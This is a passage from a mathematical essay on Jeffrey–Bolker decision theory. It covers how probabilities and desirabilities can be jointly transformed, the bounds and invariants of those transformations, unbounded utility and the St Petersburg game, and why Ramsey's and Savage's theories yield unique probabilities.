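| Right in R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.233 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
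| Left in R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.371 | 0.358 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Right | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.496 | 0.142 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| L-world | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| R-world | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 |

Left ranks above Right in both versions. Each world still has probability 1/2, because each was originally as desirable as T. But the path and the world are no longer independent, and taking either path is now evidence that the other would have been better. The probability of R-world given that the traveller goes left is 0.32/0.43, or about 0.75, and the probability of L-world given that she goes right is about 0.69.

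The stakes change to compensate. The gap between the two paths doubles from 2 to 4 in L-world, but grows only from 1 to about 1.45 in R-world. (Demski's write-up gives 0.9 for the R-world gap, which does not match a direct calculation.) L-world therefore matters more relative to R-world than before, which is enough to keep Left ahead even though going left makes L-world unlikely.

Demski also remarks that both paths in R-world now have positive desirability. This is only because the rotation moved the zero. T now has desirability 0.58, so the swamp, at 0.06, is still bad news.

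Demski admits having no good intuitive account of what the traveller with the rotated numbers is thinking. Samet and Schmeidler's ordering suggests that the rotation has made her a pessimist. From best to worst, the four combinations now have probabilities 0.11, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.39, and she is about 72 per cent confident that she will end up on the wrong path.

### How far this example can turn

The positivity condition requires every arrow to point to the right after the turn. The golden city has a slope of 1, so its arrow starts 45 degrees above the horizontal. An anticlockwise turn of 45 degrees would make it vertical, with zero probability and no defined slope, and a larger turn would make its probability negative. A clockwise turn has the same limit, since the arrow for the badlands starts 45 degrees below the horizontal. So c has the same range as in the running example.

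For preferences in general, Demski requires that all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some straight line through the origin. The direction perpendicular to any such line can serve as the probability axis.

Garrabrant prefers a slightly weaker condition: only the impossible proposition is at the origin. In an atomless collection, this still prevents two arrows from pointing in opposite directions, because otherwise one could combine parts of the two propositions into a possible proposition whose arrow had zero length. But it allows an arrow to lie on the dividing line. Such a proposition would have zero probability and infinite desirability, either positive or negative, though the condition doesn't allow both kinds at once. Slopes can't be used to compare a vertical arrow with others, but the rule of preferring whatever lies further anticlockwise still works.

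### Exchanging probability and total value

When every desirability is positive, all the arrows lie in the upper right quarter of the plane, and a clockwise turn of 90 degrees keeps them to the right of the vertical axis. This turn sends (P, Q) to (Q, −P). The old total value becomes the new probability, and the new desirability is

−P/Q = −1/V.

Nesov described this exchange in two steps. The first step swaps P and Q, which gives desirabilities of 1/V. This reverses the ranking, so the agent would have to seek the lowest number. The second step changes the sign, which restores the original order.

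The running example shows that the exchange is an ordinary admissible transformation. If we move the zero and unit so that Good, Neutral and Bad have desirabilities 3/2, 1 and 1/2, their total values are 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the same as the probabilities we got earlier with c = 1/2. The exchange gives new desirabilities of −2/3, −1 and −2, which become the earlier 2/3, 0 and −2 if we double them and add 2. We can read any shift towards good propositions as an exchange in the same way, because P·(1 + cV) is the total value on a scale where desirability is 1 + cV.

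Nesov's general formula for mixing the two measures contains an error. As printed, it is

p' = αp + (1 − β)q

q' = βq + (1 − α)p,

with the condition that α is greater than β. The determinant is αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β), which simplifies to α + β − 1. The correct condition is therefore that α + β is greater than 1, provided the new p' stays positive. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the stated condition holds but the correct one fails. Desirabilities of 3/2, 1 and 1/2 then become about 0.47, 0.54 and 0.67, and the ranking turns upside down. The condition α > β would be right for a slightly different second equation, q' = βp + (1 − β)q, with p' = αp + (1 − α)q as the first.

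### Is it only a mathematical trick?

Some readers of both posts were unimpressed. They argued that any ranking fits many numerical scales, so it is unsurprising that one can write a scale as a ratio, call the denominator "probability" and find other ratios that give the same order.

But after most changes of scale, no probability function fits the new desirabilities. Suppose we cube every desirability in the running example. Bad stays at −1, while "not Bad" goes from 1/3 to 1/27, so the formula that recovers probabilities from desirabilities gives Bad a probability of 1/28. Now divide Bad into two halves by a coin toss. The desirability of each half's negation goes from 1/7 to 1/343, so the formula gives each half a probability of 1/344. The halves add up to 1/172, not 1/28. Cubing therefore preserves the ranking but not additivity, and only the rotations and the familiar changes of scale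 preserve both.

Finance uses a related trade-off. Traders price options with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which typically give more weight to losses than the traders' own estimates do, and this lets them treat every extra dollar as equally valuable. In some cases the match with the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation is exact. Suppose M dollars have desirability M/(1 + M) for one agent, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, and desirability M for another. The two agents rank propositions the same way if the first agent's weight on each outcome is 1 + M times the second's. This is the transformation with c = 1, up to normalisation. In general, though, risk-neutral probabilities weight each outcome by the value of an extra dollar there, which gives the right prices for small trades but does not preserve a ranking of all propositions.

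The algebra does not settle whether the horizontal coordinate deserves to be called belief, which is a question about the interpretation of the theory.

### Is the correlation absurd?

The other common complaint was about the traveller. Nothing in the story connects her path with the hidden fact of which world she is in, so how can rotating a graph make one evidence for the other? And why should a decision depend on the probability of taking each path?

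Demski's answer to the second question is that it doesn't. Multiplying both coordinates of "Left in L-world" and "Left in R-world" by the same positive number changes the length of the arrow for Left but not its slope, so we could make Left ten times as likely as Right without changing which path is better.

On the first question, Demski accepts that the correlation is strange but regards it as a counterintuitive fact about the theory. That seems right, since the correlation doesn't require the path to influence the world in some mysterious way. Many people, for example, believe that whichever queue they join will be the slow one. If the traveller regards path and world as independent, the rotated numbers misdescribe her, but her ranking of propositions would be the same either way, so an observer would have to assume independence to rule those numbers out.

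The objection is stronger for someone who wants advice about what to do. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should ignore evidence her act provides about things it cannot affect, so they would keep each world at its overall probability whichever path the traveller took. In Demski's example this doesn't change the advice, because after the rotation going left gains 4 in one world and loses 1.45 in the other, and the worlds are equally likely.

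With other payoffs, the rotation can change what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose that left and right are worth 0.8 and 0.2 in L-world, and −0.75 and −0.25 in R-world, again with four equal probabilities. A causal decision theorist goes left, since left has an expected value of 0.025 and right has −0.025. After a rotation with c = 1/2, L-world has probability 5/8, and the four desirabilities, in the same order, are about 0.57, 0.18, −1.2 and −0.29. The causal calculation now gives about −0.09 for left and 0.01 for right, so it favours right. Jeffrey's calculation, which uses the probability of each world given the path, favours left both before and after the rotation.

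## How far probabilities can move and what stays fixed

The best and worst propositions in an agent's ranking limit how far her probabilities can move. With V(T) = 0 again, P' = P·(1 + cV), and positivity requires 1 + cV(A) > 0 for every proposition A. Let M be the supremum of her desirabilities, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and m the infimum, the largest number that none of them falls below. Unless she is indifferent between all propositions, M is positive and m is negative, because T's desirability of 0 is a weighted average of the desirabilities of any proposition and its negation.

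If c is positive, 1 + cV is smallest for the worst propositions, so the floor sets the limit: 1 + cm > 0 gives c < −1/m. If c is negative, the best propositions set the limit, and 1 + cM > 0 gives c > −1/M. The range is therefore

−1/M < c < −1/m.

An endpoint is also allowed if no proposition reaches the corresponding bound. For example, if every V(A) is strictly above m, then c can equal −1/m, because 1 − V(A)/m is positive for every A. Jeffrey discusses the limits on c in a section of *The Logic of Decision* titled "Bounds on c".

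In the running example, M = 1 and m = −1. Good and Bad reach these bounds, so c lies strictly between −1 and 1. The probability of Good, (1 + c)/4, can therefore take any value strictly between 0 and 1/2.

For any proposition, P'(A) = P(A) + cQ(A), so the interval open to its probability has width

|Q(A)|·(1/M − 1/m).

Good and "Good or Neutral" both have a total value of 1/4, so the probability of each can vary over a range of width 1/2. Good's probability can lie between 0 and 1/2, and that of "Good or Neutral" between 1/2 and 1.

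Extremely desirable or undesirable possibilities leave probabilities less room to move, however improbable those possibilities are. Suppose we cut two slivers out of Neutral, each with probability 1/1000, and give them desirabilities of 100 and −100. V(T) is still 0, but c must now lie between −1/100 and 1/100, so the probability of Good can only vary between 0.2475 and 0.2525. Slivers with a probability of one in a billion would have the same effect.

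### Unbounded desirability

If desirability has no ceiling, −1/M becomes zero and c can't be negative. An observer can then shift probability towards good propositions but not bad ones. If desirability has no floor, the reverse is true.

Broome points out that an agent whose desirabilities have no upper bound need not feel very strongly about anything, because a change of representation can always remove unboundedness on one side and can often create it. Suppose an agent cares only about where a spinner stops on a scale from −1 to 1. Every position is equally likely, and her utility equals the position. Every proposition in her ranking has positive probability, so its desirability is an average over many positions and never reaches 1 or −1. Both endpoints of the range of c are therefore allowed.

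| c | Weight of position u, relative to the original | Utility of position u | Desirabilities lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 − u | u/(1 − u) | −1/2 and +∞ |
| 0 | 1 | u | −1 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 + u | u/(1 + u) | −∞ and 1/2 |

All three rows represent the same preferences. In the top row desirability has no ceiling, in the bottom row it has no floor, and in the middle row it has both. (Joyce's stricter condition, that 1 + cV must never come arbitrarily close to zero, would exclude the top and bottom rows if we started from the middle one.)

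Taking reciprocals makes it easier to see what is going on. With a = 1, V' = V/(1 + cV), so

1/V' = 1/V + c.

The transformation adds the same number to the reciprocal of every desirability other than zero. It can move 1/M to zero, which removes the ceiling, or move 1/m to zero, which removes the floor. Both reciprocals move by the same amount, so the difference 1/M − 1/m stays fixed. It is 2 in every row of the table and equals the length of the range of c.

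If desirability is unbounded in both directions, the distance is zero. Any positive c would make 1 + cV negative for some sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative c would make it negative for some sufficiently good one, so c must be 0 and the probability is unique. If the distance is zero in one representation, it is zero in all of them, so this kind of unboundedness is a property of the preferences themselves. Joyce calls a preference ranking unbounded when every utility function representing it is unbounded, which is an equivalent condition.

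Broome could find no clear account in Bolker's or Jeffrey's work of what such preferences are like. An agent who has them can rank no proposition at the very top or bottom, but this doesn't distinguish them, because the same is true of the agent with the spinner, whose preferences are bounded. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque". The distance between reciprocals is also an exact test, but applying it requires the numbers, so we can't use it to learn what to look for in a person's preferences.

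Whether a probability is unique or can vary slightly can also depend on very improbable possibilities. Suppose the utilities of the possible worlds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Desirability is then unbounded in both directions, so every probability is fixed, and the probability of a better-than-average world is 1/2. If we remove all the worlds more than ten standard deviations from the mean, which together have a probability of less than 1 in 10²², c is no longer fixed at 0 but can take any value from −0.1 to 0.1. The probability of a better-than-average world can then be anything from about 0.46 to 0.54.

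### The St Petersburg game

Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons for an agent never to have unbounded preferences, and gives the St Petersburg paradox as an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, you win 2ⁿ dollars. You have a 1/2 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite.

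If extra money matters less and less to you, the game may have a finite expected utility. But if your desirabilities have no upper limit, replacing the dollars with prizes whose desirabilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on makes the expected utility infinite again. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, points out that adding a dollar to every payoff would then not make the game any better, and that a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing would be worth as much as playing for certain.

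Broome replies that nobody can build this game out of propositions that keep their own probabilities. The argument requires the prize worth 2ⁿ to have a probability of exactly 1/2ⁿ, but in Jeffrey's theory we can't just attach a prize to a coin toss. The agent already has some probability for getting each prize, and averaging requires every total value to be finite. Suppose her probability for the prize worth 2ⁿ is 1/4ⁿ. The total values are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, while the probabilities add up to 1/3. The proposition that she gets one of the prizes therefore has a desirability of 3, even though the desirabilities of the individual prizes have no upper limit.

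This shows that unbounded desirability is consistent with the axioms. Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the game "is a liar", because there isn't enough money in the world to cover the payoffs, and printing more would cause inflation until the largest prizes were worth little. Hájek objects that an agent's decisions depend on what she believes about the bank, whatever the facts are. If she gives the offer one chance in a trillion of being genuine, its expected value is a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite. She could give it no chance, but then she would be certain about something that logic doesn't settle, and Jeffrey wanted a theory of belief without such certainties. Limiting all desirabilities would avoid the problem, but then every agent's preferences would leave her probabilities indeterminate.

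Hájek reads Jeffrey's axioms as constraining beliefs and desires jointly. An agent may be sure that the coin is fair but increasingly doubt that the bank will pay as the prizes grow. She might assign a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ to the first head landing on toss 100, and a far smaller probability to that result followed by full payment. Hájek admits that this is odd, because the probability she may assign to a payment then depends on how much she would like to receive it.

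Unbounded desirabilities can also cause a difficulty when an agent's probabilities change. If she becomes certain of a proposition B, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and B", which was finite. But Jeffrey held that experience can also change the probabilities of a set of alternatives without making her certain of any of them. If such an experience changed the probability of the prize worth 2ⁿ from 1/4ⁿ to something proportional to 1/2ⁿ, the prospect of getting one of the prizes would become infinitely desirable, which the axioms forbid. This cannot happen if her desirabilities are bounded.

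Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, offer some support for Joyce with a different argument. They argue that infinite utilities are not a problem in themselves. But people whose preferences give rise to the paradox can't give the game any value that an outcome could have. These people also violate an infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says roughly that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. This criticism doesn't apply to an agent who satisfies Bolker's axioms, because such an agent doesn't include the game in their ranking.

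Joyce's argument therefore doesn't prove that unbounded preferences are irrational within Jeffrey's theory, but that is no reason to expect people to have them. Broome, who has to assume that everyone has unbounded preferences in a theorem about social choice, says this assumption requires a large coincidence. Anyone who wants to infer probabilities from preferences should assume that c can vary to some extent.

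### What no transformation can change

However large that room is, some quantities stay the same throughout it.

If A is level with T, then V(A) = 0 and P'(A) = P(A)·(1 + 0) = P(A). All representations therefore agree on the probability of any proposition that is neither good news nor bad. In the running example, Neutral and "Good or Bad" keep their probability of 1/2. The agent doesn't care about the coin, so "the first toss lands heads" also keeps its probability of 1/2, and an observer can tell that she thinks the coin is fair. When c is not zero, only propositions level with T keep the same probability.

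If A and B are equally desirable, then 1 + cV is the same for both, and so

P'(A)/P'(B) = P(A)/P(B).

The probability of Good can vary from 0 to 1/2, but Half of Good is half as probable as Good in every representation. If A and B are not equally desirable, the transformation multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by (1 + cV(A))/(1 + cV(B)), which differs from 1 whenever c is not zero.

When total value is measured from the status quo, so that V(T) = 0, the transformation changes only its unit (Q' = aQ). Ratios of total values therefore stay fixed. The product of probability and desirability is the same size for Good as for Bad, with the opposite sign, whatever probability the agent assigns to Good.

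Desirabilities have an invariant of their own, but it takes four of them. For desirabilities v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, all different, the cross-ratio is

[(v₁ − v₃)·(v₂ − v₄)] / [(v₂ − v₃)·(v₁ − v₄)].

In the example, Good, "Good or Neutral", Neutral and Bad have desirabilities 1, 1/3, 0 and −1. Good is 3 times as far above Neutral as "Good or Neutral" is, but only 3/2 times as far above Bad. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the cross-ratio, 2. With c = 1/2, the desirabilities become 2/3, 2/7, 0 and −2. The two ratios change to 7/3 and 7/6, but the cross-ratio is still 2.

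The proof that the cross-ratio stays fixed uses the formula for the difference between two new desirabilities, which is the old difference multiplied by ad − bc and divided by the factors cv + d for the two propositions. Each of the four propositions appears once in the numerator of the cross-ratio and once in the denominator, so its factor cancels, and so does (ad − bc)². Similarly, the cross-ratio of four railway sleepers is the same in a perspective drawing as on the ground.

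The transformation does not preserve the ratio of two desirability differences. When c = 1/2, the step from Neutral to Good divided by the step from Bad to Neutral changes from 1 to 1/3. Neutral appears in both steps, so its factor cancels, and the remaining factors for Bad and Good multiply the ratio by (1/2)/(3/2).

On a temperature scale, we can choose the numbers for two temperatures and all the others follow. Here we can choose three, subject to positivity. If Good, Neutral and Bad are to have desirabilities 2/3, 0 and −2, the cross-ratio gives an equation for the desirability x of "Good or Neutral":

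(2/3)(x + 2) / [x·(8/3)] = 2.

This simplifies to x + 2 = 8x, so x = 2/7, as in the earlier table. A single extra fact can remove the remaining freedom. If we knew that the steps from Bad to Neutral and from Neutral to Good were equally large for this agent, c would have to be zero.

### Manifest confidence

An agent's preferences can also determine which of two propositions is more probable without determining either probability. Joyce calls the resulting comparisons her manifest confidence ranking, in which A is at least as probable as B if and only if P(A) is at least as large as P(B) in every representation of her preferences.

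We don't need to check every representation, because

P'(A) − P'(B) = [P(A) − P(B)] + c·[Q(A) − Q(B)].

This is a straight line in c, so if it isn't negative at either end of the range of c, it can't be negative in between. We therefore only need to compare the probabilities at the two ends, or their limits where an end is not allowed. Here are those values for the running example.

| Proposition | Probability as c approaches −1 | Probability as c approaches 1 |
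|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 1/2 | 0 |
| Good or Neutral | 1/2 | 1 |
| Good or Bad | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neutral or Bad | 1 | 1/2 |
| T | 1 | 1 |

Neutral is at least as probable as Good in both columns, so an observer can tell that the agent is more confident of Neutral. The order of Good and Bad reverses between the columns, as does the order of "Good or Neutral" and "Neutral or Bad". The preferences determine the order of the other 19 pairs, but not of these two.

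This small table makes the manifest ranking look more complete than it is. In the original representation, Good is a thousand times as probable as a thousandth part of Bad. But with c = −0.999, Good has a probability of 0.00025 and that part of Bad has about 0.0005. Someone with these numbers thinks that Good has one chance in 4,000 and would be about 2,000 times as good as Bad would be bad, yet her preferences between propositions are exactly the same as before. No proposition at the very top of a ranking is manifestly more probable than any proposition below the top, however improbable the lower one originally was, because the top proposition's probability approaches zero at one end of c's range while the other's does not.

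The manifest ranking is complete only if c can take just one value. Otherwise, starting from a representation inside the range, we can find two equally probable propositions, A and B, with different desirabilities. This is possible because an atomless collection lets us reduce the more probable of two propositions until its probability matches the other's, without changing its desirability. The difference between their new probabilities is c·[Q(A) − Q(B)], which is positive for some admissible values of c and negative for others. Joyce takes such gaps as a reason to give belief its own rules, separate from those for preference.

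### When only a few things matter

Samet and Schmeidler describe all the representations for an agent who cares about finitely many consequences. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the editors accept it, ask for a revision or reject it. Whether Alice or Bob handles the paper doesn't matter to her in itself, but if Alice is more likely than Bob to accept it, Eve would rather learn that Alice has it.

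Samet and Schmeidler's model combines Savage's theory with Jeffrey's. In Savage's theory, a state of the world doesn't specify what the agent does, so it doesn't determine the consequence either. Samet and Schmeidler hold one act fixed, here the submission to this journal, so that each state includes a consequence. They then rank events, which are sets of states, as Jeffrey ranks propositions. Two of their seven axioms are close to averaging and impartiality. Another, which has no counterpart in Bolker's theory, requires that once Eve knows the consequence, no further news changes how desirable things are.

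This axiom lets an observer identify the consequences from Eve's preferences. They are the largest events that she cannot divide into more and less welcome parts. "The paper needs a revision" is a consequence, but "Alice handles the paper" is not, because Eve would rather learn that Alice has accepted the paper than that Alice wants a revision. In Savage's theory, by contrast, an observer has to know or guess the consequences before deriving anything from the agent's choices.

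A ranking satisfies the seven axioms exactly when some probability and utility represent it. All the probabilities that can represent a given ranking agree on how likely each event is given each consequence, because the parts of a consequence are equally desirable, which fixes the ratios of their probabilities. They differ only on how likely the consequences are. Samet and Schmeidler prove that these probabilities, ordered by optimism, form a line segment that extends until some consequence would have probability zero. Conversely, every such segment is the set of possible probabilities for some ranking.

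Their worked example has three consequences, each with probability 1/3, and utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Take any event, remove a small share of the middle consequence from it, and add half as large a share of each of the other two. Neither the probability of the event nor its desirability changes. Since the ranking reveals when two equally desirable events are also equally probable, the exchange must leave the probability unchanged in every other representation as well. If the new probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃, from worst to best, it follows that

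q₁/2 + q₃/2 = q₂.

(The q₃ on the right in the published version is a misprint.) The three probabilities add up to 1, so q₂ must be 1/3, and the other two can divide the remaining 2/3 in any proportion. The segment runs from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (0, 1/3, 2/3), excluding both endpoints. The formula for the range of c gives the same segment. Measured from T, the utilities are −1/2, 0 and 1/2, so c lies between −2 and 2, and the best consequence has probability (1 + c/2)/3.

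The same reasoning explains why there is only one degree of freedom, however many consequences there are. With n consequences, each of the n − 2 between the worst and the best gives one equation like the one above, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 gives another. These n − 1 equations for n unknown probabilities leave a line of solutions. Samet and Schmeidler, citing the second edition of Jeffrey's book, report that Gödel suggested the linear structure of the set of representations to Jeffrey.

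Here is their example with a second representation from the same segment.

| Consequence | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Best | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The change is a fractional linear transformation with a = 3/2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2. The new desirability is (3V/2)/(V + 1/2), and the new probability is P·(V + 1/2). T has desirability 1/2, so cV(T) + d = 1, as normalisation requires.

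With the new numbers, the agent thinks the best consequence three times as likely as the worst. But she gains only a third as much in going from the middle to the best as in going from the worst to the middle, whereas originally the two gains were equal. In Samet and Schmeidler's terms she is more optimistic and also more content, and they prove that the two always balance exactly. For any three neighbouring consequences, call them low, middle and high, the product

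[V(high) − V(middle)] / [V(middle) − V(low)] × P(high)/P(low)

is the same in every representation. In their example it is 1 × 1 before the change and 1/3 × 3 after it. The difference formula shows why. The transformation multiplies the ratio of utility gains by (cV(low) + d)/(cV(high) + d) and the ratio of probabilities by the inverse of this. Neither ratio is invariant, but their product is.

If there are only two consequences, there is no middle one to add an equation, so the segment contains every possible pair of positive probabilities. Suppose the journal never asks for revisions, so Eve's paper will be either accepted or rejected. She then ranks news by how much more likely it is if the paper will be accepted than if it will be rejected, and this doesn't depend on how likely acceptance was to begin with. She would rather hear that Alice has the paper whether she thinks the chance of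 acceptance is 1% or 99%, so we can't tell from her preferences how likely she thinks acceptance is.

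## Why other decision theories obtain unique probabilities

Eve's ranking of news about her paper doesn't reveal how likely she thinks acceptance is, but her choices between bets might. Suppose you offer her a choice between two bets. The first gives her a bottle of wine if the journal accepts the paper, the second gives her the same bottle if the journal rejects it, and both give her nothing otherwise. If she prefers the first bet, she presumably thinks acceptance is more likely. If she is indifferent, she presumably gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

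As Broome describes it, Savage tests whether any two events are equally probable by taking two outcomes that the agent does not find equally good, attaching one to each event, and then swapping them. The events are equally probable exactly when the swap makes no difference to her. Savage's fourth postulate is that the result of the test must not depend on which outcomes are used. If Eve doesn't mind which event brings the wine, she mustn't mind which brings a holiday either.

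Bolker's impartiality test can compare the probabilities of two propositions only if they are equally desirable, because each proposition has its own desirability. Savage can compare the probabilities of acceptance and rejection because he attaches prizes to them whose value doesn't depend on how desirable acceptance and rejection are.

### Ramsey's coin

Frank Ramsey had already devised such a test in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Bradley (2004) reconstructs Ramsey's method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. The method starts with what Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent wants anything else. For most people, "the coin will land heads" is close enough to neutral. Suppose you prefer sun tomorrow to snow, but are indifferent between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails". Then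 you must think heads and tails equally likely.

You can now use the coin to measure desirability. An outcome lies halfway between two others if you find it exactly as good as a gamble that gives one of them on heads and the other on tails. By repeating this, you can divide the scale as finely as you like. Suppose Eve finds getting a box of chocolates halfway between getting nothing and getting the wine, and getting a single chocolate bar halfway between getting nothing and getting the box. If getting nothing has desirability 0 and getting the wine has desirability 1, getting the bar has desirability 1/4.

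The last step measures the probability of any proposition E. If Z for certain is exactly as good as "X if E, Y if not", then

P(E) = [V(Z) − V(Y)] / [V(X) − V(Y)].

If Eve finds the chocolate bar as good as the bet that pays wine on acceptance, her probability for acceptance is 1/4. The zero and unit of desirability cancel, as in the earlier formula for P(A). In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott sets out a version of Ramsey's theorem in which desirability is unique only up to the choice of zero and unit, but the numbers representing belief are unique.

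Unlike Jeffrey's theory, Ramsey's lets us attach any outcome to heads and any other to tails. The coin alone does not explain the difference between the theories, because every representation in the running example with Good, Neutral and Bad already gives heads and tails equal probability. The nearest thing in Jeffrey's theory to the gamble "Good if heads, Bad if tails" is the proposition that either Good is true and the coin lands heads or Bad is true and it lands tails.

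| c | V(Good) | V(Bad) | "Good if heads, Bad if tails" | "Good and heads, or Bad and tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | −2 | −2/3 | 0 |
| −1/2 | 2 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The proposition is as desirable as Neutral in every row. When c = 1/2, for example, Bad is three times as bad as Good is good, but Good is three times as likely as Bad given the proposition, so the two effects cancel. The gamble instead gives Good and Bad a probability of 1/2 each, so its desirability is −c/(1 − c²), which is 0 only if c = 0.

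One question about the gamble would therefore determine c. If the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a proposition whose desirability is V in the first row's representation, then c = −V. An agent with the numbers in the second row would be indifferent between the gamble and propositions that have desirability −1/2 in the first row's representation.

### Gambles that nobody could offer

According to Broome, Jeffrey and Bolker explained the difference by pointing out that other theories start from a richer set of preferences, which covers every assignment of outcomes to events. Fewer combinations of probabilities and utilities fit this larger set of preferences.

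Some of these data are odd. A bet that pays wine if the journal accepts Eve's paper is easy to arrange, but "Good if heads, Bad if tails" requires a coin to determine how everything turns out. Broome's example is a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin affects the weather, so an agent who ranks the gamble has to imagine causes working differently from how she believes they work. In Jeffrey's theory she keeps her actual beliefs about causes, which Jeffrey considered the theory's main advantage. The theory also permits weaker axioms. Averaging requires "A or B" to lie between A and B at the probabilities they already have, while the much-criticised independence axiom of other theories implies this for mixtures of A and B at any probabilities.

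Some assignments are incoherent as well as causally impossible, because they give a state a consequence that contradicts the state's own description. For example, an act might assign "Eve never publishes anything" to a state in which the journal publishes her paper. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* argues that a set containing all acts must contain incoherent ones. It considers three ways of dealing with them and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs.

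Jeffrey also raised a practical objection to Ramsey. To get a sincere choice between weather gambles, an experimenter would have to convince the subject that a coin toss could determine the weather. That would change her beliefs, perhaps including the ones the experimenter wanted to measure. Bradley replies that the experimenter can ask which gamble she would prefer if both were reliable. She then has to reflect on her preferences and report them. Bradley accepts this and argues that Ramsey could have accepted it too, since Ramsey rejected only the idea that people can directly introspect how strongly they believe something. This seems an adequate defence of Ramsey, but the method no longer infers beliefs from behaviour alone.

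### Which prospects must exist

Joyce complains that the unique probabilities of rival theories are "mostly smoke and mirrors". For any two events X and Y, these theories need prospects A and B such that A is exactly as good if X happens as B is if Y happens, and A is exactly as good if X doesn't happen as B is if Y doesn't happen. Such prospects are sometimes easy to find, since a small cash prize may be worth about the same to you whether or not it rains in Peru. But if X is that your children flourish and Y is that a war kills everyone you know, it is hard to think of any prize that would make the two outcomes equally good. Joyce argues that uniqueness requires suitable prospects for every pair of events, and that there are often no plausible candidates for events at opposite ends of a ranking.

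Savage obtains unique probabilities from constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state of the world. Bradley, reconstructing Ramsey, instead assumes that for any propositions P and Q there is a proposition R such that "P and R" is exactly as welcome as Q. He defends this by arguing that however good or bad something is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it is not. Joyce calls a very similar assumption in Bradley's earlier work problematic. The running example violates Bradley's assumption because all the parts of Bad are equally unwelcome, so none is as welcome as Good. Real misfortunes may be more varied, but the assumption would still require some version of every misfortune to be as welcome as the best thing the agent can think of.

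Perhaps the best reply on Savage's behalf is Elliott's general defence of theories of this kind, which is that their assumptions about which prospects exist are idealisations for the purpose of measurement. A number with infinitely many decimal places is an extremely precise description of a belief, so we should expect to need an extremely rich set of preferences to obtain one. The theory of length relies on a similar idealisation, that one could always lay another rod end to end with the last. Elliott adds that weakening the assumptions usually still leaves fairly tight bounds on a person's degrees of belief. *Context-dependent Utilities* also develops a version of Savage's theory that does not require a constant act for every consequence, although it covers fewer acts.

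This reply is convincing for everyday events, since prizes of roughly equal worth are easy to find. It is weaker for events at opposite extremes of the agent's ranking, because matching prizes are hardest to imagine for them. These are also the events whose relative probabilities Jeffrey's theory constrains least.

### When a prize is worth more in one state

Even if we grant Savage every gamble, we need a further assumption to derive probabilities. Our conclusion that Eve thinks acceptance and rejection equally likely if she is indifferent between the two wine bets assumes that she values the wine equally in both cases. She might want it more after a rejection, as a consolation. If it would then be worth three times as much to her, she would be indifferent between the bets when acceptance had a probability of 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 = 1/4 × 3.

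The same manoeuvre works for all acts at once. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, f(s) the consequence of act f in that state, and u the utility of consequences. Choose any positive weights k(s) for which the products p(s)k(s) add up to 1. Then

Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) = Σ [p(s)k(s)]·[u(f(s))/k(s)],

where the sums run over all states. The factors k(s) cancel, so every act keeps its expected utility and no choice between acts changes. But the probabilities are now p(s)k(s), and a consequence x is worth u(x)/k(s), which depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

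Aumann (1987) put the problem to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. The economist Jacques Drèze had noticed it ten years before the letter, and Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane have raised it since 1990. Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* states the hidden assumption that a constant act must also have the same utility in every state.

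Savage's postulates seem designed to rule out state-dependent utility, but they exclude only some kinds of it. If a rejection tripled the value of wine to Eve but not the value of a holiday, the swap test would give different results for the two prizes, which would violate the fourth postulate. If a rejection tripled the value of everything, the test would give the same wrong result for every prize. Stricter postulates of the same kind would not help, because the two descriptions of Eve rank all acts the same way. Seidenfeld and colleagues call state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

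Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that, with suitable weights, we can give everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates the same probabilities, provided that none of them thinks any state impossible. Nor can we tell from a person's choices which states she thinks impossible. For example, someone who ignores all bets on her own death may be certain that she will survive, or she may have no use for prizes if she is dead.

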